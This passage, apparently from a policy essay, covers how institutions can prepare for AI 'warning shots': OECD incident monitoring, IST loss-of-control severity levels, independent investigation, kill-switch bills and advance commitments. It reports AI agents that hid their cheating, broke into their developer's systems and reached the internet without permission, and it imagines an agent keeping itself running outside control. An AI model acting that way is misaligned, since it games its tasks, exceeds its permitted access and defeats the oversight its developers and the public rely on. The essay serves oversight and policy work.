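More recent warnings are harder to compare. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider catastrophe highly likely on the present course, but they include misuse and war between great powers along with loss of control. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. Neither forecast includes an estimate of how many smaller disasters would come first. Someone who has become more worried because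 AI is improving faster should probably expect fewer useful warnings, because faster progress leaves less time for them before a takeover becomes possible.

### Preparing to use a warning

People can't learn from incidents they never hear about, so one proposal is to keep better records. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that separates AI incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which it could credibly occur. The hazards include near misses, but also much weaker evidence. OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026), for example, covers an official's remarks and the export controls that followed. The monitor also relies on news reports, so it couldn't have listed the false report about the ship until CNN revealed it months later.

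The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, wants officials to look for signs that people are losing control of AI, much as intelligence agencies look for signs of an attack. IST's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026) describes five levels of severity. At Level 3, the signs are serious but people can still correct the problem. At Level 4, people may be unable to correct it, and the AI may be concealing what it does or working against its safeguards.

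The July break-in shows how hard these levels could be to apply. OpenAI could have ended the agents' runs at any time, which suggests Level 3. But the agents were trying to hide their cheating and had broken into their developer's own systems, which sounds more like Level 4. Unless officials decide beforehand which of these facts matters more, they might spend the first days of the next incident arguing about which level applies.

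Independent investigation would help people trust the record. According to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the break-in, the team took no payment from OpenAI and considered the company's cooperation an excellent precedent. METR (2026) stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. But the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and its planned fixes, which are among the things other developers and governments most need to know about. OpenAI could also have refused any outside investigation.

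A legal right of access would solve that problem. Air accident investigators don't need an airline's permission to examine a wreck, and AI investigators could have similar powers over logs and models. The senators who wrote about the false report on the ship asked for something close to this. According to IANS, they wanted the inspectors general to have unrestricted access and more of their findings made public. But inspectors general work inside the government they investigate, so they are less independent than outside researchers.

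Developers and governments can also agree on their responses in advance. OpenAI is writing clearer rules about which teams must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown. Such rules might have helped in late May, when one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

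A ready-made bill saves time but doesn't guarantee support. The AI Kill Switch Act was ready within days of OpenAI's disclosure (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*), but it was still in committee months later. Senator Josh Hawley wants AI developers to face product-liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). If Congress set such standards now, courts could apply them after the next incident without waiting for another vote.

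Deciding in advance what counts as a warning would also help. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that much stronger regulation may eventually be justified, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. A company or government could state today what that evidence would be. For example, it could promise to support a pause if an agent kept itself running outside its developer's control for a week. Such an event would then be harder to dismiss as a minor bug, because people would have decided beforehand what it meant.

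A company that has promised to pause if it finds a certain behaviour has a reason not to look for it. Outside investigators would be more likely to look. A promise tied to one behaviour could also fail to cover a danger that nobody had predicted, so it should be only a minimum commitment.

People who prepare for warnings may be tempted to exaggerate weak ones or even stage one. Staging a harmful event would be wrong for the same reasons as letting one happen. Exaggeration is a more common temptation, since a researcher who believes millions of lives are at stake may feel justified in making an ambiguous test result sound alarming. But sceptics who discovered this would have good reason to doubt the next report, even if it was accurate.
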